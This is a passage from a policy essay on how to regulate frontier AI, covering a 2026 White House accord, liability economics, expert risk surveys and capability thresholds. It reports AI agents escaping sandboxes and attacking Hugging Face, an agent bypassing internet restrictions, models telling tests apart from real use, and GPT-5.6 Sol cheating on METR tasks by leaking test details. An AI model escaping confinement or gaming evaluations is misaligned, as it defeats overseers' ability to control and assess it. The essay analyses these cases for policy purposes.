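The larger gap concerns models still in development. No sector regulator was clearly responsible when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the agents were not a medical device or an aircraft and nobody had bought them. Laws against hacking mostly punish people who intend to break in. Victims and officials can still act after an accident. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal agencies investigating alleged harms more and more aggressively. Before an accident, however, the public would depend mainly on the company.

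### The White House accord

The Competitive Enterprise Institute praised company self-regulation as "regulation by markets". It considers this faster and more precise than government rules because a firm whose product fails loses money and reputation. In 2026 the Trump administration took a similar approach toward frontier AI developers.

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

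Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not get into other computer systems unexpectedly. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any faults. An external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls independently. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them. The company's monitoring of its models applies during training as well as after release, so the accord as written covers accidents inside a company that Gottheimer's bill would miss.

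Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also has no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to work out standards themselves. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), includes the statement that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Consumer protection law might help a little, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated breaking a published privacy policy as deceiving customers, but nobody has yet tested whether that reasoning would extend to a safety pledge.

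The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge, and the other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

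The Force has 120 days from its first official meeting on 15 October, when it adopted a charter, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what to do (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report should therefore arrive by mid-February 2027. The meeting reportedly did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, however, Clayton said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reported that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. Such a requirement would move the administration some way towards the disclosure laws it has so far avoided.

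CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that the Force met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The auditors will start work up to a month before the companies need any minimum standards, which the companies will write themselves. The board committees may also be weaker than they sound. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

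### How companies have kept their promises

President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. The average score was about half marks, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The low scores do not prove neglect, since a company might have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their word.

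The Competitive Enterprise Institute's example of good self-regulation turned out badly. It commended OpenAI for promising a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

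Anthropic's scaling policy, which set out its if-then commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can have an honest reason to drop such a pledge, because if it stops alone it loses customers to rivals, and the dangerous models may appear anyway. But that reasoning counts against self-regulation, since only a rule that bound every competitor would remove the disadvantage of stopping.

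Companies paused some work in 2026 without any law requiring it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions during training in September, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

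OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is the best evidence for self-regulation, because the company found the fault before the public had the model. The pauses in training are weaker evidence, because they came after agents had escaped and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The September failure came less than a month after it restarted its largest run.

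Competitors may also break the law by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei called in September for developers to pace their work, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination. OpenAI, which signed the accord, wants more than voluntary action. It argued in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that choices about AI "should be made through democratic processes" and that the federal government has abilities no private firm can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence.

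### If the systems are as dangerous as some people fear

If supporters of a ban are right that a system more capable than people could escape control and do permanent damage, Hanson's point about ignorance would still be a good reason not to write detailed technical rules, since nobody would know what to put in them, but it would no longer be a good reason to let development continue. People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their mistakes. Hanson did consider a firm losing control of a clever AI, and compared it to a military coup, which is bad for one country but not especially bad for the rest of the world. That comparison assumes that many AI systems of similar strength would keep the uncontrolled one in check.

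The argument that regulation would lose us the benefits of AI would mostly fail, because a delay only postpones those benefits. It would still count against a careless rule that also delayed harmless systems.

Regulating uses would fail in the most dangerous case, because a system that escaped during training would not yet have any users. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would help against a weak rogue system, but perhaps not against one that outclassed the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they ask policymakers to be ready to change course. Their other proposals, such as early warning systems and incident reporting, would be useful whether or not they are right about AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, rejects their premise but suggests that their policies may be right anyway,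 because defenders will need strong AI even more if attackers' abilities are growing unusually fast.

The worry about concentrated power would grow, since whoever legally controlled such a system could do enormous harm with it. But Howard's remedy of publishing the model would be disastrous if the model could escape control or help someone kill millions of people. He would have to choose between trusting a few licensed companies and their regulators, and letting anyone run the model.

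## Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

Opponents of advance rules would leave most AI accidents to the courts, which can act only after something has gone wrong. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation to work out when lawsuits are good enough. He considered four factors: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

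Ordinary accidents can mostly be left to the courts. A tree surgeon knows better than any official which branches hang over a road, and officials who inspected every tree surgeon would spend most of their time on careful ones. Courts get involved only after an accident. Shavell (2012) showed that this gives negligence law, under which a firm pays only if it was careless, an inherent cost advantage over regulation. But a firm has too little reason to prevent damage if it could never pay for it, or if its victims would struggle to prove who hurt them.

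### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models how much a firm spends on preventing accidents. The firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best if the firm chooses the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm that fears only lawsuits instead minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that its victims sue, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If the victims might not sue, or the harm exceeds the assets, the firm will spend less on care than it should.

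A hypothetical AI company with $100 billion of assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $1 trillion. Spending $2 billion a year on security would halve that chance, reducing society's expected loss by $5 billion a year. But the company cannot lose more than its $100 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $0.5 billion a year. Managers who thought only about money would therefore refuse to spend the $2 billion.

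Different numbers give different answers:

| Invented case | Society's yearly gain | Firm's yearly gain | Does the firm spend the $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | No, though it should |
| Firm has $500 billion of assets | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Firm has $500 billion, but victims sue only half the time | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | No, though it should |
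| Original firm, but the accident would cost $80 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | No, and it is right not to |

For a trillion-dollar accident, the company takes the precaution only if its assets, multiplied by the chance of a suit, are at least $400 billion. If the chance of a suit is below 40 per cent, no company would take it, however rich. Liability works better when the precaution is cheaper. If it cost $0.4 billion, even the original company would take it.

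The last row of the table is a point in favour of the courts, because a regulator who required the precaution of every AI company would make this one waste $1.6 billion a year. Shavell assumed that officials cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so they have to set one standard for all. The best standard requires the care that suits a firm of average risk, which makes safer firms spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

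Market value is also a poor guide to what victims could collect. Much of an AI company's value is what investors expect it to earn, and those expectations would collapse after a catastrophe.

Real managers care about more than money, and the worst accidents would kill them too, but they might underestimate the danger. Shavell extended his model to cases where officials know something about the risk that firms do not. An intelligence agency, for example, might know that a foreign government is trying to steal a particular model. A firm that underestimates its risk takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take, and a standard based on what officials know can correct that.

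A government could also strengthen the incentive without a safety standard, by charging the company each year for the harm it can expect to cause. In the original example, the charge would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the company would have good reason to spend $2 billion on the precaution. Compulsory insurance would work similarly if the insurer checked the company's security and set the premium accordingly. Both schemes require an estimate of the chance of an accident, and nobody has a reliable figure for a human-level system. It is also hard to imagine an insurer that could pay $1 trillion.

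Shavell thought governments were broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. AI can cause both kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives a small business bad tax advice, the developer can pay and the victim knows whom to sue. If a model helped somebody release a virus, the damage could exceed the value of any company, and investigators might never find out which model the attacker had used. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The cost of running a regulator is also less of an objection for AI than for tree surgery, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which is a good reason to let them choose how to meet a safety requirement, but that knowledge would not enable them to pay for a catastrophe.

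Shavell recommended using both regulation and lawsuits in most cases. Officials would set a minimum standard somewhat lower than they would set if there were no courts, and the more dangerous firms would do more than the minimum because they could still be sued. This doesn't work if a firm's assets are so small compared with the possible harm that lawsuits hardly affect it. The standard should then be as strict as it would be without courts. The approach also depends on firms remaining liable after they meet the standard. Scherer's certification scheme and the early form of California's SB 813 would have weakened that liability by giving certified developers some protection in court.

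### The value of waiting

Officials in Shavell's model choose once, using what they already know. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible choices that people make while they are still learning. Suppose a government floods a valley for a dam and then discovers that the valley was worth more than the electricity. It cannot get the valley back. If it leaves the valley alone this year, it can still build the dam next year. Keeping both options open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value and which an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

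An invented example shows how large this value can be. Suppose a company could publish an open-weight model that has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless and bringing $10 billion of benefits, and a 10 per cent chance of helping criminals do $60 billion of damage. Publishing it now is worth $3 billion on average. Now suppose a year of testing would show which kind of model it was, and the delay would cost $2 billion of the benefits. The company would publish only if the tests went well, and the average value would rise to $7.2 billion. Waiting would be better unless the delay cost more than about two-thirds of the benefits.

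Supporters of a ban can point out that nobody can recall a published model, or perhaps an escaped system, but opponents can reply that rules are hard to undo too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the damage it is meant to prevent. In 1977, after rats fed large doses of saccharin developed bladder cancer, the US Congress required a warning label on foods containing the sweetener. Scientists later concluded that saccharin caused the rats' tumours in a way that did not apply to people, but the label stayed until 2000. A licensing agency would be harder to remove than a label, because its staff and the companies it had already licensed would want to keep it.

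Still, the two mistakes are not equally hard to correct. Legislators can repeal a bad law or let it expire. Any deaths among patients waiting for a treatment that the law had delayed would be a serious and permanent loss, but the survivors could discover the mistake and change course. They might be unable to do so if a more capable AI system had taken control.

The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the 1974 argument had assumed "independent learning", in which information about the consequences arrives with time whether or not anyone builds anything. Only some knowledge about AI arrives this way. Researchers can keep studying existing models, but they usually find out what a new model does by training and testing it. In the open-weight example, if a year passed and nobody learned anything, the company would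 face the same risk with less to gain, and publishing would be worth only $1.2 billion. The company would have done better to publish at once, or not to publish at all if it was unwilling to take the risk.

The main disagreement between people who want a long pause and people who think one would be wasted is probably over how much researchers can learn from existing AI systems. Supporters expect researchers to use the time to learn how to control AI with these systems, while opponents expect most of the useful lessons to come from building and using the next ones. A pause is more valuable if governments pay for safety research while it lasts, and much less valuable if its rules prevent that research.

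### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

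The report makes no policy recommendations. Its contributors include Bengio, who supports a ban on superintelligence, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued against licensing. They would resolve the dilemma very differently, but both sides can accept the dilemma as a description of the problem.

The evidence may also get harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Supporters of advance regulation want the law to impose roughly the same burden of proof, under which companies must act unless they can show that a model is safe. However, the companies still released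 the models, and the same uncertainty might not have persuaded them to accept a long delay.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for more evidence can be used to put off regulation indefinitely. They objected to requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation, not to using evidence. Such a standard, they said, leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and companies control much of the relevant information. They wanted the first rules to help people find and study the risks.

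The history of leaded petrol supports those who say regulators should not wait. In 1925, after workers making the lead additive had died, the US Surgeon General held a conference on its safety. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the industry, argued that the additive should stay on sale unless somebody could show that it was dangerous to the public. For the next four decades, much of the research came from his industry-funded laboratory and found no danger. The United States did not start removing lead from petrol until the 1970s. Kehoe's demand for proof was a poor safeguard, though it sounded reasonable, because the people best placed to find the proof had the least interest in finding it.

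It would be unfair to treat every request for evidence this way. Legislators can act on weak evidence, as they did with the saccharin label, and a company that asks for proof may be right that the danger is small. Requests for evidence are more credible when the people making them also support rules that would produce it. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, favour transparency requirements and incident reporting. A company that opposed licensing because the risks were unproven, and then opposed reporting requirements as well, would be much harder to believe.

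Researchers agree more about reporting rules than about any other kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out where AI researchers from around the world agree, asks policymakers to establish more "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. The researchers were split on "red lines" (legal limits that AI development must not cross), but almost all favoured transparency. Reporting rules also help with the difficulty that Fisher and Hanemann raised, because they let outsiders learn from systems that companies are building anyway.

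But reporting helps only if the evidence comes early enough to act on, which is one reason the speed of AI progress matters so much to this question.

### If years of progress took months

On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) updated Good's argument about machines that design better machines, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

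GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, summarises the mechanism as follows. Only a few thousand people now do research on frontier AI. If AI systems could do all of that work, a company could run many copies at once, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those copies would help build better successors, which would do the work faster still. As evidence that this has begun, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

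They do not claim that the explosion is certain. InfoCom reports that they name several things that could slow or prevent it, including limits on computing hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome at least the last two. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes some observers who regard AI tools in research as the start of Good's feedback loop and others who compare them to using a spreadsheet instead of paper. Field and colleagues similarly found university researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. People at the companies see the newest systems first, but they also have money and careers invested in the idea that those systems are extraordinary.

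If Chan and colleagues are right, waiting for evidence would become much more dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to set minimum requirements. If AI advanced as much in that time as it now does in five years, the rules would be out of date by the time they were finished, and officials would have learned a great deal too late to use it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before they know whether an explosion will happen. They suggest placing auditors inside the companies, making the companies report how much of their research AI does, and building the means to shut down risky experiments. They also suggest limiting how fast AI's abilities can grow, though nobody has yet worked out how to measure that growth well enough to enforce a limit.

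Most of these preparations would cost little if the explosion never happened. The speed limit could cost a lot, so governments would need better evidence to impose it than to send in auditors.

### What experts think the odds are

Chan and colleagues warn that people could permanently lose control of superintelligent systems, but GovAI's summary gives no probability for this. Several surveys have asked experts to estimate one. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In another version of the question, which specified that people had been unable to control the AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second figure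 should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament that compared specialists in particular dangers, including AI, with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent. The two groups' estimates barely moved towards each other, even though the groups exchanged arguments for months and the organisers paid for persuasive ones.

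Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. Severin Field's earlier survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the general form of Russell's point about the coffee robot and its off switch. The least worried experts tended to know the fewest such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who already worry might be more likely to read about them. Yet 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

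These figures are enough to reject the claim that only a few eccentrics take the danger seriously. They also show that expert opinion does not support Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster. They are much less useful as measurements of the risk. Nobody can check a forecast about extinction in time to act on it, and people who forecast elections well may not forecast AI well. In the same 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but that does not make them wrong about whether it will kill people. The surveys are also older than the agents that broke out of their tests in 2026, and respondents might answer differently now.

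Even so, the disagreement between the groups matters for policy. The specialists' median for extinction, spread evenly over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, is about one in 2,600 a year, or about four times the one-in-10,000 limit that British regulators generally apply to industrial hazards. The superforecasters' figure is about one in 20,000 a year, half the limit. An official who trusted the superforecasters might conclude that the risk was only just tolerable, and most regulators worry more about one accident that kills everyone than about the same number of separate deaths.

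Some people who gave low estimates of the risk may have assumed that governments would step in, so it can be circular to cite those estimates as a reason to do nothing, as opponents of regulation sometimes do. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1 per cent because they expect regulators to stop the most dangerous projects, the estimate is a reason to have regulators.

Supporters of regulation make a different mistake when they treat a high estimate of risk as proof that their own rule is worthwhile. The $2 billion precaution in the example was worth buying because it cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A rule that left the risk at 1 per cent would have wasted the money. Survey respondents estimated how likely a catastrophe is, but a legislator also needs to know how much a particular bill would change that likelihood. Forecasters could try to estimate this for a licence, an audit or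 a pause, and their answers would be more useful than another average of how worried experts are.

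## Can a regulator tell how capable a system is?

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city council could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law in 1900, but had no particular reason to. By 1960 it had many reasons, but the city had already built car parks, ring roads and suburbs that nobody could reach on foot.

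AI makes the first half of the dilemma harder, because officials may not know what a system can do even after its maker has finished it. Any law on human-level AI needs a trigger, a test for which systems or companies the law covers. Legislators would like to base the trigger on a system's abilities, but these are hard to measure and harder to predict, so they have mostly settled for things they can count, such as arithmetic operations and dollars.

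### How well people have foreseen progress

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that people find easy and machines find hard, released a set of small interactive games without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7 per cent on the set-up the foundation uses to compare models, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A regulator who had concluded in March that machines were years away from learning to play such games would have been proved wrong within six months.

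Specialists also misjudge AI capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives models software tasks, most of which skilled people have also done. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 50% success. In January 2026 the best model's time horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks METR put a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, half her forecast with ten months of the year remaining. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours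 literally, because the true figure could have been from about 5 to 66 hours.

Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared them with OpenAI's records of how its AI agents did on real work inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the agents could finish 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

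Forecasts of human-level AI differ by more than twenty years. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, though this is a company target, not a neutral forecast. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, assuming human-level AI arrives this century. Definitions explain part of the difference, since the panel's definition requires a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It would be irresponsible to write any of these dates into law, so the trigger for regulation has to depend on the system or the company building it.

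### Counting operations

One advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer has to book chips before a training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. Another is that two engineers who count the operations will get similar answers, which can't be expected of two people judging whether a model is "human-level". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute thresholds as an indirect measure of risk for these reasons, and because they let regulators step in early.

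The drawback is that the computation needed to produce a given ability keeps falling, to about a third of the previous year's level each year by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations would take 10^25/3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23, after three years. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would take 10^25/6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^22. A job that once occupied 10,000 H100 chips for a month would need about 370 chips for a month in the first case and 46 in the second.

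One comparison fits the slower rate fairly well. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released 21 months later, took about 3.4 × 10^24 and did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. V3 used about a sixth of the computation, close to the one-seventh expected from threefold yearly improvement. It would have fallen below the thresholds in both the EU's AI Act and the American ban bill.

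*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. The table starts with a largest run of 10^26 operations and assumes fourfold annual growth.

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the same ability, improving threefold a year | Operations needed for the same ability, improving sixfold a year | Largest training run |
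|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations therefore stops covering small models with the abilities that worried legislators, and starts covering ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26, they expected the number to rise from 2 to 81. Their totals include models that nobody will offer in Europe, so fewer would fall under EU law. Even so, a company with a middling customer-service model could have the same duties as the firm leading the field.

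Correcting the first fault requires lowering the threshold and correcting the second requires raising it, so an official has to decide what the threshold is for. If it is meant to catch a known ability, such as helping a beginner make a weapon, it should fall every year, and it will soon reach training runs that a university department could afford. If it is meant to catch the newest systems because nobody knows what they can do, it should rise with the largest runs. The first human-level AI will probably come from one of those runs, so a rising threshold is better suited to governing its creation.

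Even experts who favour strict limits disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban training above a specified number of operations. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. One proposal would start licensing or monitoring at 10^22, while two others would start at 10^25.

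Training is also only part of what makes a system capable. A developer can let a finished model work on a problem for hours instead of seconds, or run thousands of copies at once, and get results that the model could not produce in a short chat. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold rules it compared imposes duties based on the computation a company uses to run a model. Companies can also get around a training threshold by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers) or by splitting the work across several runs that they report separately. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no government has an independent technical way to check whether reported figures are accurate or whether a company has disclosed every relevant run.

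### Counting money

Some laws use the developer's size instead. California has a $500 million revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would use a combination of revenue and spending. Accountants already audit these numbers. A company knows at the end of its financial year whether it is covered, and a better training method does not change that. A duty that applies to a whole company can also cover models it never releases.

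Revenue mostly reflects how many customers a company has, so it is a poor guide to what the company is building. A revenue test would most clearly miss a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. It would also miss government laboratories, which have no revenue. A threshold based on money also wouldn't cover thirty people who download a strong open-weight model and spend $5 million training it to attack computer networks, even if their version became the best hacking system in the world.

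A trigger based on training cost has a different weakness, because developers could leave out some costs unless the law specified which ones count. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set its threshold at $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Legislators would need rules on failed runs, salaries and chips that the developer already owned.

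The California report describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Operations and dollars are easy to measure, but they are not what ought to attract scrutiny.

### Testing the model itself

Legislators could instead attach duties to what a model can do. The ban bill attempts this in words, by comparing a model with people across most domains. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put a number on general ability. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the number of hours the task takes a skilled person. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model completes 10-hour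 tasks half the time and 2.5-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. A legislator would have to choose which success rate to use, and in this example choosing 80 per cent instead of 50 would cut the result to a quarter.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests used to mark its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the last figure being more than five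 years of full-time work.

Suppose a law covered any model with a horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure and covered otherwise, and a court might have to choose. Cheating should count as failure if the law is meant to test whether a model can do a job properly. But if the worry is damage, the regulator ought to care that a model can break into the marking system. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids this choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

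METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. That was a sensible judgement, but a company facing a fine of millions of dollars a day could easily challenge it in court.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can find the upper limit of a model's ability only with tasks the model fails, and by early 2026 the best models were completing some of METR's hardest tasks. New tasks are expensive because someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. To take invented figures, fifty tasks of 200 hours each, with three engineers attempting each task at $100 an hour, would cost $3 million. Each attempt would take five weeks of full-time work, during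 which a developer might release another model.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Models did much worse on the new tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When asked to design new tests of AI, the models did not produce one that METR's staff considered useful.

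A high score can therefore overstate what a model would do in an ordinary job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace most office workers. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that a computer can mark them and that the model never has to deal with anyone else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, on the company's own projects, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models. A single average would hide that difference, and a regulator who cared about AI research would want to know which of those jobs was slowing people down.

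A test can also understate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC games, but 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers. Officials who test a model with their own software might underestimate what it can do for users who have the developer's software.

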